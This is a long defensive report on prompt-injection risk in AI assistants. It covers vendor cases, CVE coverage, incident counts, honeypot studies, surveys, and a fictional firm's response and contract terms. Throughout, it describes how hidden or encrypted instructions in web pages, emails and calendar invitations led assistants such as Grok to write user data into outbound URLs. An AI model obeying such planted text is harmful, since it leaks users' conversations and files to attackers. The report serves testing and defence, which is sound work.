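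AppOmni also has a product to sell. It announced the product, which blocks attacks on Now Assist, on 19 November 2025 (AppOmni, 2025), and Costello's article recommends it. The free measures in the same article, supervision and separate teams, deal with the attack more directly.

ServiceNow has since loosened some defaults and tightened others. Its *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default*, updated in June 2026, says that some agents now turn on automatically when a new customer installs a Now Assist product. A patch listed in its *Now Assist AI agents release notes* denies access by default under new types of permission for agents. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, describes two controls of this kind, one for who may use an agent and one for which data the agent may open. Restricting who may use an agent wouldn't have stopped Costello's attack, because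 the administrator was entitled to use both agents. Restricting the data could have stopped it, if the firm had blocked the agents from opening the confidential tickets.

A buyer can settle most of this dispute with two rounds of tests, one on a fresh installation with the vendor's default settings and one with the settings in the vendor's security guide. If an attack works only in the first round, the buyer needs to change the settings before rollout and should check them again after each upgrade. If it works in both, the buyer has no safer setting to choose and the vendor has a flaw to fix, whatever the vendor calls it. Rovo's web-search switch would be an example of the latter case, since PromptArmor had already chosen the cautious setting.

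Such a review of settings is also useful against other leaks, because a bad default can expose files even if nobody has planted hostile text. In *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking*, Fadilpašić (November 2026) blamed default options for the agent's exposure of confidential data.

### Grok: still leaking after eleven weeks

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack that began with an ordinary request to summarise a web page. The page contained encrypted instructions, which filters couldn't read but Grok could decrypt. Grok then put the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and all their prompts from the conversation into a web address and opened it. The user saw no warning and was not asked to approve anything.

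Adversa reported the attack to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and didn't answer further messages sent on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, 77 days after the report. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported on 20 August that Grok was still leaking data. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) repeats Ars Technica's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

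The attack worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts, according to Cyber Security News. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 19% to 64%. The other attempts failed because of decryption mistakes, and no safeguard blocked the attack. A model better at running code might therefore have leaked more often.

xAI had also been slow to treat such reports as security flaws before. In 2024, the independent researcher behind Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* showed that hidden text in documents could control Grok's answers. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes the researcher's complaint that xAI closed all of the reports as "Informational", after several weeks of questions. That was at least a decision, and a customer could plan around it. Silence is harder to interpret, because xAI may have been working on a repair in August without telling anyone.

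Adversa published 78 days after its report and PromptArmor 74 days after its own, both short of the 90 days researchers commonly allow. Adversa withheld the working attack text, and its early warning let customers protect themselves before a fix. The attack on Grok stole the contents of the current conversation, so opening a new chat before asking about an outside page would have exposed much less. A firm could also have barred Grok from confidential work until xAI confirmed a fix.

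Adversa used the same technique on Google's Gemini to get forbidden material, but it didn't report this to Google, whose programme for reporting flaws excludes jailbreaks. The technique's success rate against Gemini fell sharply between June and August anyway. Adversa can't tell whether Google changed its filters, its model or both.

### Which flaws get a CVE

All four Drupal advisories from December 2025 to September 2026 have CVE identifiers. The flaws are in code that customers download, and each is fixed in a specific version. The Hacker News searched two US government databases on 8 August and found no identifier for either Rovo flaw. Cyber Security News reports that the Grok flaw has none. Flaws in hosted services can also have identifiers, as Microsoft's records for Copilot show. In these cases, whether a flaw received an identifier seems to have depended more on the vendor's practice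 than on the flaw's severity, though so few cases can't establish a general rule.

OSV's *CVE-2025-13981* (2026), a database record for the December Drupal flaw, gives it a CVSS score of 4.4, and OpenCVE (2026) gives the June flaw 6.1. Both scores count as medium. RovoBlast could take API keys and internal documents after a single click and stayed open for eight months, yet a firm that followed only CVE records would not have learned of it. A vendor that regards the behaviour as intended, as ServiceNow did, sees no flaw that needs a CVE number.

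Even when a record exists, its wording may not show the connection to AI attacks. Drupal's December advisory names prompt injection as the attacker's method, but the OSV description mentions only cross-site scripting, as does the OpenCVE description of the June flaw. Searching CVE descriptions for "prompt injection" would miss both flaws, so a count based on that search would be too low.

CVE records can also arrive late. The December record appeared on 28 January 2026, eight weeks after Drupal's advisory, and the June record took 16 days. In the meantime, attackers could read the advisories, while a firm that relied on a CVE feed would not have known about the flaws. A firm should also follow each AI tool vendor's advisories and changes to its security documentation. For hosted tools, bug-bounty disclosures and researchers' posts are also worth checking, since they were the main public sources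 on Rovo and Grok.

### Where researchers have looked

These products were not chosen as a representative sample of AI tools. Atlassian pays for reports, and 402 outside researchers took part in its bounty programmes in a single quarter, according to its *Bug Bounty September 2025 Update*. Drupal's code is public, so anyone can read it. Varonis, PromptArmor, AppOmni and Adversa all sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to study products that many potential customers use. A small vendor with no bounty programme may have worse flaws but no published cases.

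Published cases also give a distorted picture of how vendors respond. Researchers often write about an open flaw because the vendor has stopped answering. Vendors that fix a flaw quickly and quietly, or whose own staff find it first, may never appear in the press. The AI Agent Index found no published outside testing of ServiceNow's agents, so AppOmni's discovery of one weakness gives little indication of how many others there might be.

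None of the reports on Rovo, ServiceNow or Grok identifies a real victim, and Drupal classed September's flaw as theoretical. Incident records are inconsistent about whether such demonstrations count as incidents. The AI Agent Index lists the ServiceNow case as research, not as an incident. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the use of Grok as "directly linked to harm", although Adversa's researchers used their own example data in the demonstration.

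## Incident counts, repair rates and surveys of organisations

The published flaws in Copilot, Rovo and Grok show what can go wrong, but not how often. OWASP has made the largest attempt at a count, for the 2026 edition of its list of risks in language-model applications. Its project leaders gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Using classifiers, software that sorts text into categories, they found that 6,639 had enough detail to assign to a type of risk, according to ReversingLabs, which interviewed the project's co-chair, Steve Wilson. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement.

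In the new ranking, a vote among practitioners counts for three quarters and the records for one quarter. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection came first overall but would have missed the top ten on the records alone. The project leaders gave the records less weight because they didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people.

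Prompt injection therefore ranks first because of the vote. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two rankings, injection's first place among the voters and eleventh in the records would have given it 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11), behind any risk placed third in both. Disclosure of sensitive information is second on the list, and Invicti says the vote and the records fully agree on it. OWASP probably combined scores instead of ranks, with injection far ahead among the voters.

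If each record counted towards only one risk, injection could have had up to 603 records and still missed the top ten, because at least ten other risks must have had as many or more, which limits injection to one in eleven records.

### What an incident record counts

Many of the records that OWASP calls incidents come from vulnerability databases, where each record describes a flaw in a product, perhaps one that a researcher found using made-up data. A flaw gets one record whether attackers used it against a thousand firms or none. Databases of harms count events instead, so the 6,639 records mix flaws with events and can't be used to calculate a firm's yearly chance of an attack.

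Injection flaws can also be missing from such databases or hard to recognise in them. The Rovo and Grok flaws had no CVE identifier, and the database descriptions of two Drupal flaws mentioned only cross-site scripting.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied this problem in GitHub's security advisories for open-source software. They searched for terms such as the names of AI companies and models, and found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. The advisories list the affected package, the severity and the type of coding error, but have no field for whether a language model was involved, so the researchers had to read about all 133 affected packages to find out. They judged that 33 packages, which accounted for 35 of the advisories, had nothing to do with language models.

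They then drew 100 of the remaining 260 advisories at random, and two people labelled each one using OWASP's 2025 categories. An advisory could have several labels, and 37 did. The most common were:

| Risk | Share of the 100 advisories |
|---|---|
| Supply chain (compromised or faulty components) | 44% |
| Excessive agency | 20% |
| Prompt injection | 18% |

Injection ranked third in this study but would have missed the top ten in OWASP's records. With a sample of 100 from 260, the true share could be from about 12% to 24%, and even the low end is more than one in eleven. The two counts cover different material, since Shifat and colleagues looked only at open-source packages and allowed several labels. But they also had people read how each attack would work. The official label for one advisory in their study, for a package called spacy-llm, correctly describes a code injection error but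 omits that an attacker reaches it through a prompt template. A count based on such labels would miss the connection with language models.

Part of the gap between OWASP's vote and its records may come from how people categorise the records. An injection that makes an agent leak a contract could reasonably be categorised as injection, disclosure of sensitive information or excessive agency, and only the first category would raise injection's rank.

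### Four explanations for the low count

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Invicti goes further and says the low count means the defences are working.

This is possible, but the count can't establish it. OWASP would need to show that well-defended firms have fewer incidents than poorly defended ones, and neither the vote nor the records compare them. Filters and model training are also unlikely to explain the low count by themselves, because patient, adaptive attackers got past most of them. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers improve their techniques faster than models learn to detect them, which would normally lead to more successful attacks. Limits on what an agent may do could still explain part of the low count.

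Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems* that Wilson, OWASP's co-lead, is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company. Invicti and ReversingLabs also sell security products. All of them benefit from the claim that the low number of incidents proves the value of defence, though that doesn't make the claim wrong.

Another explanation is that victims don't notice the attacks. The employee in the earlier mail example saw only a good summary, and several of the Copilot attacks would have looked like normal traffic to Microsoft's services. This would also help explain the opposite result for misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but which was near the top in the records. Users can often see that an answer is wrong, and AI tools can give wrong answers without being attacked.

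Victims may also notice and keep quiet, or report the theft without knowing that an injection caused it. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers selling in the EU have had to report actively exploited flaws to the authorities within 24 hours. That could eventually produce better counts, but Constantin points out that the law covers products, not how a firm deploys an agent.

Finally, serious attacks may be rare. Stolen passwords and ordinary phishing still work, and a criminal who can get into a mailbox that way has little reason to experiment with the owner's AI assistant.

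These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should find if it is true | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Defences work | Many blocked attempts, and more thefts at firms with weaker protection | Logs of blocked and successful attempts from firms with different safeguards |
| Victims don't notice | Unreported thefts in old logs | Searches of past logs each time researchers publish a new attack |
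| Victims or databases don't record it | More cases in confidential records than in public ones | Insurance claims, and a sample of OWASP's records relabelled by hand |
| Few attackers try | Few attempts even against unprotected tools | Decoy assistants, and scans of real incoming mail |

A firm can estimate what share of injections it detects by planting harmless ones in its own incoming mail. If it plants 50 over a year and its monitoring detects 10, it can estimate that it detects about one in five. Detecting no real injections in the same year would then be weak reassurance, because even if there had been 13, the firm would have had a 5.5% chance (0.8¹³) of missing them all. The estimate assumes that real injections are as easy to detect as the planted ones, but a careful attacker's are probably harder.

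### Injections on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) provides the best public data on attempted injections. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and checked the 27,860 matches, partly by grouping similar ones and inspecting examples. Of these matches, 12,075 were instructions meant for an AI system. Others were harmless mentions, such as tutorials about prompt injection.

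The researchers call the practice widespread, but they found injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. They treat these figures as a lower limit. They also used two search engines that index internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. The extra cases are useful as examples but can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers retrieved only matching pages from these search engines.

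Most of the authors of these injections weren't trying to steal anything:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by getting it to produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Override the system's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
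| Steal data | 13 |

Some injections had more than one aim, so the figures add up to more than the total. Of the 13 that sought data, nine asked only for the system prompt. Another 157, counted under disruption, contained destructive commands, for example to delete database tables. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had written 81% of the injections, and fewer than 2% were in comments or other user posts. Much of this is a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages, but the injections could still spoil the work of a firm's AI research assistant if it opened one of those pages.

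The researchers also tested 100 different injections by giving the page containing each one to 13 models in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The closed-source models did so in 5 of 800 runs and the small open ones in 50 of 1,200. In six runs, a model detected the injection but still followed it.

Models followed 3.9% of the injections when software had reduced the page to plain text, and 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code. The code often shows that a passage is hidden, and converting it to plain text removes this clue. Part of the difference may come from failed runs, since a fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model. A firm testing a tool that reads web pages should ask which format the model receives and plant its test text in real pages, so that the vendor's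 software does the conversion.

None of these 81 successes caused harm. The models had no tools, and the instruction could be as trivial as answering in German. If a connected agent followed such an instruction, the effects could be more serious, but the agent's other safeguards might also prevent them.

The search was more likely to find crude attacks than disguised ones. Cato's researchers had to make their instructions to Copilot look like legitimate work requests, and a search for typical phrases would probably have missed them. It would also have missed injections in other languages, in private mail, and on pages that show hostile text only to AI visitors. Khodayari and colleagues mention that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported disguised injections in its own traffic data, so some attackers do use methods that this search couldn't detect.

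They also cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in Common Crawl in February 2026 than in November 2025. The number of injections can rise without more attackers, because a single large site that adds a hidden line to every page can produce hundreds of new cases. In the October data, five of the ten most common wordings each appeared on only one or two hosts. About two thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then, so many of these texts are old.

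Averages for the whole web can also mislead a firm about its own documents. Markovic (2026), in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*, quotes Mike Loukides of O'Reilly Media, who cites a study in which roughly one CV in a hundred contained hidden text aimed at AI software. That is more than a thousand times the rate on web pages. At that rate, a firm with 2,000 applicants should expect about 20 such CVs, although some of the hidden text may be keywords rather than instructions. Applicants have a reason to hide such text and a good idea of what kind of software will read it. A recruitment tool therefore needs this test more urgently than the web figures suggest.

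### Decoys and criminal tools

Researchers can also watch attackers by setting up honeypots, decoy systems that look vulnerable and record what visitors do. *OllamaDrama*, from September 2026, describes decoys that imitated language-model servers left open to the internet. Attackers scanned the decoys and interacted with nearly every exposed function. Some tried prompt injection to get passwords or other credentials out of the model. Prompt injection was also among the ways attackers tried to collect conversations, system prompts and files (*OllamaDrama*, 2026).

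Besides prompt injection, the same visitors used older methods, such as getting the server to fetch internal addresses or running code to mine cryptocurrency. The credentials in the decoys didn't work, so the study couldn't show what the attackers would have done with real ones. An open model server is also a poor stand-in for a business assistant that outsiders can reach only by email. A decoy mailbox with an assistant that reads it would be a closer test.

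*InferD*, another honeypot study, published in October 2026, notes that researchers have so far documented prompt injection, poisoned retrieval documents and hostile tools mostly under controlled conditions. This could be because few attackers try these methods, but it could equally be because detection is poor, since attacks in real traffic can be documented only if someone is monitoring it.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. Successful attacks on current models take more skill than they used to, and ready-made tools let less skilled people attempt them. But the report doesn't show that anyone has stolen data with these tools, and the reports on Copilot, Rovo, ServiceNow and Grok didn't identify a victim either. There is good evidence that people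 attempt injections and that injections can work on real products, but much less evidence that criminals have caused serious losses this way.

### How often flaws get repaired

The published product cases can't give a repair rate, because the vendor's response often decided whether and when researchers published.

Shifat and colleagues cite a study of ordinary open-source software by Alfadel and others, which covered 1,396 vulnerability reports on 698 Python packages. Flaws often went undiscovered for more than three years, and more than half had no fix when they became public. The study is relevant to AI tools because 162 of the 295 AI-related advisories concerned packages from the main Python collection. However, it doesn't show how many of those AI flaws remain unfixed, and it doesn't cover hosted services or the models themselves.

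Penetration tests, in which a firm pays people to attack its systems, avoid some of this selection because the tester has a list of everything found and can return to see what has changed. But the results come only from firms willing to pay for a test, which probably take security more seriously than most. Buyers also need to know how the testing company calculated its figures.

An average repair time means little without the share of flaws still unrepaired. Suppose testers find ten serious flaws in AI tools. Four are repaired, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and six are still open after 180 days. The average repair time for the four repaired flaws is 25 days, but the median for all ten is more than 180 days, because over half were still open by then.

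The definition of a repair matters even more for prompt injection. If the testers in this example reword their attacks and still reach their goal through two of the four repaired flaws, the repair rate falls from 40% to 20%. A company that repeats only the original attacks will still report 40%.

Some of the six open flaws may also be beyond the firm's control. It can't retrain the model, so a flaw might stay open until the provider acts, or the firm might remove the connector that made the attack dangerous. A useful record would put each flaw in one of four groups: repaired and retested with new attacks, contained by removing access, waiting for a vendor, or knowingly accepted. A repair rate would be misleading if it counted containment as a failure, since removing access can be the most effective step available to the firm, or if it counted accepted flaws as repaired, since the firm has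 done nothing about them.

### What security staff worry about

O'Reilly Media, which publishes technical books and sells training, surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026 and paid for its own research. Markovic reports the main results:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Met AI-generated phishing in the past year | 55% |
| Worried about data leaking through commercial AI tools | 49% |
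| Worried about staff trusting AI output that nobody has checked | 49% |
| Worried about AI-generated phishing | About 25% |
| Worried about prompt injection | 11% |

Eleven per cent of the 209 respondents is about 23 people. Even if the 209 were a random sample of the profession, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 16%. The article describes the answers as main or top concerns, so some of the other 89% may think injection is fairly serious but less urgent than leaks by staff.

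Still, O'Reilly's result is hard to reconcile with OWASP's vote, in which practitioners put injection first. OWASP asked about risks in applications built on language models, while O'Reilly's list included phishing and careless colleagues. The respondents probably differed too. People who contribute to an OWASP project on language models are likely to build or attack such systems, and many general security staff have never tested one. The specialists may understand injection better, or they may overrate it because they work on it. Since the vote makes up three quarters of OWASP's ranking, a different group of voters could have changed the order considerably.

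Loukides thinks 11% is too low and points to the hidden text in CVs. On the evidence so far, firms in general could reasonably worry less about prompt injection than about staff pasting contracts into unapproved tools, which over half of the respondents said happens at least occasionally. But a firm about to connect an assistant to its mail and contracts is adding a route for prompt injection that the average respondent may not have.

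The sources agree more closely about permissions. When O'Reilly asked about AI agents, respondents worried most about agents with too much access or no obvious owner. Excessive agency rose to third place in OWASP's list, supported by both the vote and the records, and it came second in the advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled by hand. A firm that is unsure how much to spend on injection can therefore start by cutting agents' permissions, which also limits the damage from mistakes an agent makes when it isn't under attack.

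### Having a process and testing for injection

Nearly three in four organisations in O'Reilly's survey have rules for AI use, but fewer than half of respondents called those rules comprehensive. Among those who did, 17% described the use of unapproved AI tools as widespread, compared with 35% of those with basic rules and close to 35% of those with no rules.

These figures are weak evidence that a thorough policy halves the problem. The groups were small, with at most 104 people in the first, and the same person judged both the policy and its results. Someone who thinks well of the firm's security may rate both favourably. Firms that write thorough policies probably also have more staff to enforce them.

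More importantly for a buyer, none of these answers shows whether anybody tested a tool for injection. A comprehensive policy can list approved tools, forbid staff from entering customer data and require vendors to agree by contract not to train on it. These measures are worthwhile, but a hostile email could still direct an approved assistant.

The same problem affects any survey that asks whether a firm assesses the security of AI tools before it uses them. A firm can truthfully answer yes if it does any of the following:

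- It sends the vendor a questionnaire and files the answers.
- It checks that the vendor has a certificate for its general security management.
- Its lawyers review where the vendor stores data.
- A conventional penetration test looks for weak passwords and faulty code.
- Somebody reads the model's system card and notes a low attack rate.
- A tester plants hostile text in a copy of the tool, with the permissions staff will have, and records what the tool does.

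Only the last one tests whether injection works on the firm's own version. Even so, a tester who sent ten old attacks once each would give the same answer as one who made 100 revised attempts at each of ten goals.

The person filling in the survey may not know which of these happened, especially if the purchasing department ran the assessment. Respondents also tend to give the answer that makes their firm look responsible. A firm may also have a formal process while individual departments switch on AI features in software it already owns, without treating this as a new purchase.

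Better survey questions would ask about a particular event. For the last AI tool the firm gave to staff, did anyone place hostile instructions in content the tool reads, and was that before staff had access? How many attack goals did the tester try, and how many did they achieve? Has anyone repeated the test since the vendor last changed the model? A respondent who must give a date and a number will find it harder to count a questionnaire as a test. A manager can ask the firm's own project team the same questions.

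## Coordinating a fix: procedure, contracts and legal duties

News of a flaw in an AI tool may come from the vendor, a researcher's post, a CVE feed or the firm's own tester. The firm then needs to take much the same steps in each case, though the support for them varies:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Match the notice to the tools, versions and connectors in use | Professional judgment and official guidance |
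| Judge the exposure by the firm's own data and permissions | The CVSS rules and the product cases |
| Cut access or switch off features until a fix arrives | Formal proofs, controlled tests and the product cases |
| Install the update, or get written confirmation of a server-side fix | Judgment, plus cases in which a fix covered only one route |
| Search the logs for earlier misuse | Judgment; the product cases suggest that a search will miss a lot |
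| Repeat the attack and try variants | Experiments with adaptive attackers |
| Record who accepts the remaining risk | Judgment and official guidance |

Nobody seems to have compared firms that follow such a procedure with firms that don't, so the order of its steps is also a matter of judgment. A firm that suspects a theft in progress should cut access first and consult its inventory afterwards.

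### Before a fix is available

A firm usually needs more than a product name to tell whether a notice applies to its systems. CoSnitch affected only the personal edition of Copilot, and a Drupal site's exposure depended on its exact version. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is voluntary, asks organisations to keep an inventory of their AI assets and the connections between them. A useful entry gives the edition, the version on each device, the model if the vendor names it, the connectors and their accounts, the features in use, and the person who can switch them off.

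The firm next adjusts the vendor's CVSS score with the environmental metrics, which can lower it as well as raise it. They multiply the impact on confidentiality by 1.5 where secrecy is very important and by 0.5 where it matters little. Suppose the legal department's assistant may open every contract while the marketing department's opens only published brochures. A flaw like SearchLeak would then score:

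```
Legal department:      1.5 × 3.595 + 2.835 = 8.228  →  8.3
Marketing department:  0.5 × 3.595 + 2.835 = 4.633  →  4.7
```

The adjusted score still doesn't show how many files each account can open or how easily an outsider can get the tool to read text they wrote. The firm has to find that out from its inventory and its earlier tests.

Cutting access has the best support of all the steps, because it works even if nobody understands the flaw yet. The main options, starting with the least disruptive, are:

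1. Switch off the feature that the notice names.
2. Switch off web browsing and every other feature that can contact an outside address.
3. Disconnect the most sensitive sources.
4. Require a person to approve each outgoing message, with the exact text and recipient on the screen.
5. Switch off the tool.

The second option is better for a serious flaw because the first may leave other routes open, as happened with ReLeak. Constantin reports that OWASP's Steve Wilson advises making connectors read-only, among other measures. This prevents an injection from deleting or changing records through them, but it doesn't prevent data theft, which requires only read access.

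In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends blocking network connections by default where possible and allowing only those a task needs. It also warns firms not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that firms should keep an emergency shutdown for agents that behave unexpectedly.

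Network rules work well for an agent on the firm's own machines but do much less for a hosted assistant, whose requests may leave from the vendor's servers without crossing the firm's network. For a hosted tool, the firm depends on the vendor's administrator settings, which it should test before trusting, as Rovo's web-search switch showed.

Employees also need to know what to use in the meantime. If the assistant disappears without explanation, some will paste the same contracts into a personal AI account.

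### A worked example

Tarn Valley Pumps is a fictional manufacturer, and the dates and results here are invented. Its 300 employees use a mail assistant like the one in the first section. All can open it in a browser, and 140 also have a desktop add-in. Since 14 July 2026, the assistant has shown small previews of web pages next to its answers.

**On Monday 5 October** at 9:00, the vendor emails Tarn Valley's security contact to report that an outside email can get the assistant to write mailbox text into a web address, which the preview feature then requests. The vulnerability's base score is 6.5. The vendor expects to repair its servers within the week, but the add-in has its own preview code, so customers also have to install version 4.2.1 of the add-in.

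By 9:30 the security manager has found 131 add-ins in the inventory with known versions and nine on laptops that haven't reported for weeks. The manager calls the finance department and learns of an unrecorded trial of the same assistant, connected to the accounting system. The legal department is preparing a large bid, so the manager uses the adjusted score of 8.3.

The manager exports the available logs and asks the vendor to keep its own. The administrator then switches off previews and web browsing for everyone, disconnects the contracts folder and pauses the finance trial. At 11:00 a tester asks the assistant for a preview of a page on the firm's test server, and the server still receives a request from one of the add-ins. The add-in reads its settings only when it starts, so the administrator forces a restart on every laptop. The next ten attempts produce no request.

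**On 6 and 7 October**, an analyst searches the logs for requests that contain long encoded text or words from the firm's files, and for sessions in which the assistant opened contracts when the user had asked only for a mail summary. The analyst also checks mailboxes and the assistant's stored memories for hostile instructions, and finds nothing suspicious. However, the vendor keeps the logs for only 30 days, so they start on 5 September and don't cover the first 53 days of the preview feature.

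Even complete logs would have been imperfect evidence. Mascellino reports that RovoBlast left an audit trail resembling ordinary research. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, explains that an agent misled by an attacker still acts under its own trusted identity, so its log entries look legitimate. It adds that agent logs are often long and repetitive, which makes the useful parts hard to find.

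Tarn Valley therefore replaces every password and API key that appeared in an employee's mail after 14 July. That takes a day and makes any stolen copies useless, but the firm has no equivalent fix for a stolen contract.

**8 and 9 October.** The vendor announces on Thursday that it has repaired its servers. The security manager asks it to confirm five things in writing:

- which editions and regions have the fix, and since when
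- what the software now refuses to do
- whether any other feature can still request an address that the assistant has written
- whether customers have to change a setting or delete anything
- which logs the vendor searched for misuse, and how far back they go

On Friday the vendor replies that previews now load only from sites the customer's administrator has approved. It doesn't answer the third question. By that evening, 136 of the 140 add-ins have the update. The other four are on the laptops of employees on leave, and the administrator blocks those add-ins from the assistant until they update.

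**Monday 12 October.** The tester switches previews back on in the test copy and repeats the original attack 20 times, starting from a clean state each time. No data gets out. By the method in the section on controlled tests, the 95% upper bound for the true success rate is:

```
1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139
```

If the runs are independent, an attack that works 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049).

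The test logs also show that only six of the 20 runs tested the repaired code. In 14 runs the model ignored the hostile email, so they never reached that code. In the other six the model requested the attacker's address and the software blocked the request. With no failures in six attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fix's failure rate is still 39%.

The tester can check the code without waiting for the model to obey an attacker. Acting as an ordinary user, the tester asks for previews of 50 addresses on the test server, written in different ways, and the software refuses them all. The tester also checks whether any approved site will pass a request on to an unapproved one, as Bing did in SearchLeak. Because the rule is ordinary code, the firm learns more from these varied tests than it would from another 280 repeats of the same email.

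From 13 to 15 October, the tester looks for variants by placing hostile text in email bodies, attachments, calendar invitations and shared files. In each case, the tester tries to get data out through a preview and through a link in a document that the assistant creates. The tester makes up to 100 attempts at each of the eight combinations, revising the attack after every failure. Seven combinations never succeed. On the 64th attempt at the eighth, a calendar invitation gets the assistant to create a document with contract text in a link, and the vendor's server follows the link. The vendor's list of approved sites covers previews but not documents.

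**Friday 16 October.** The tester reports this to the vendor, which confirms the flaw on 20 October and promises a fix by the end of January. Tarn Valley turns previews back on and reconnects the contracts folder, except for the bid team. It keeps document creation off. The security manager records what remains:

| Risk | State on 20 October | Who accepts it | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft through a preview | Repaired and retested | Head of IT | Next change to the model or previews |
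| Theft through a created document | Contained, because the feature is off; waiting for the vendor | Head of operations | 29 January 2027 |
| Theft between 14 July and 4 September | Unknown; no logs | Head of legal | If new evidence appears |
| Hostile text that slants a summary | Open; no complete fix expected | Head of each department that uses the tool | Every six months |

The names in the third column are a matter of judgment. Whoever accepts a risk should have to answer for the damage and have the authority to switch the tool off. A project manager with a launch date to meet is a poor choice. The five countries' agencies recommend that firms define risk ownership for agents in their policies, and DIGIT reports that the NCSC wants a human to be accountable for an agent's deployment and its access. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* adds that risk owners need to know that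 no product can fully remove the risk.

A risk acceptance without a review date tends to become permanent. If the vendor misses its January deadline, the head of operations has to decide again whether to accept the risk.

### Reporting a flaw found in the firm's own tests

Tarn Valley's report to the vendor should let the vendor reproduce the attack without seeing any real data. It should include the product version, the settings, the connectors, the made-up files, the text that worked and the log entry showing the leak. It should also state that the attack succeeded on the 64th attempt and how often the same text works when repeated. A vendor that doesn't know the success rate may try the text three times, see no leak and close the case.

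The tester should send the report to the vendor's security address or bug bounty programme, because an ordinary support desk may circulate the attack text. The firm should read the programme's terms before accepting a reward, because they may restrict whom the firm can warn. If the flaw appears to be in the model, the application vendor may need to forward the report to the model provider, and the firm can ask the vendor to confirm that it has.

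While the firm waits for the vendor, it keeps its own restrictions in place and asks for a decision by a set date. If the vendor calls the behaviour intended, as ServiceNow did, the firm has to treat its restrictions as permanent or accept the risk. If the vendor stops answering, as Atlassian and xAI did, the firm can go to a public authority. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, anyone may voluntarily report a flaw in a covered product to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The authority must protect the information, and reporting places no new duties on the firm.

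This route has limits. The CSIRT may deal with compulsory reports first, and the Act expressly requires it to inform the manufacturer only if someone is exploiting the flaw or a severe incident has occurred. The Act also doesn't cover every hosted tool.

### Contract terms that make this possible

In the example, Tarn Valley needed a vendor that answered questions, kept logs and allowed an attack on its product. A customer can't count on any of these after signing a contract that doesn't mention them. The figures below are starting points for negotiation and rest on judgment:

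| Term | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Security contact | A staffed address on each side, with an answer from a person within one working day |
| Notice of flaws | 24 hours for active misuse and 72 hours for any other confirmed serious flaw, with steps the customer can take |
| Permission to test | At any time on the customer's own accounts with made-up data, including after every fix |
| Changes to the model | 14 days' notice of a new model, new tools or a major change to the system prompt; same-day notice in an emergency |
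| Logs | Tool calls, sources read and outside requests, kept for 180 days and available within two working days |
| Right to disable | A separate switch for each connector and each outside channel, at no extra cost |
| Written closure | For each fix, what changed, where it applies and what remains open |

The contract clause that permits testing needs the most careful wording, because unauthorised access to a computer system is a crime in many countries and a vendor's standard terms may forbid attacks of any kind. The clause should name the accounts, allow automated attempts up to an agreed rate, and require the tester to stop and report if another customer's data appears. It should also let the firm hire outside testers.

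The vendor can give permission to test only its own systems. A test of its assistant may also send hostile text to the model provider and pass requests through a cloud company or a search engine. The vendor should confirm that it has these companies' consent or state which parts the tester must avoid.

Notice of flaws is harder to negotiate, because a warning to thousands of customers will probably reach some attackers too. A workable compromise is a confidential warning that names a feature to switch off but gives no technical details. For example, Microsoft could have advised customers to disable Copilot's file creation while it closed ReLeak's file route. Even this gives attackers a hint, so vendors may want to limit such warnings to serious flaws that will take more than a few weeks to fix.

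The UK code supports several of these terms. Under the code, developers and deploying organisations "shall" publish a policy for reporting flaws, and deploying organisations "shall" test before deployment with the developer's support. It only recommends that developers share their own test results. According to Burges Salmon's *The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, developers and deploying organisations should also agree in contracts how they will support users during and after an incident. A buyer can attach the code to a contract and make the relevant parts binding, including its recommendations.

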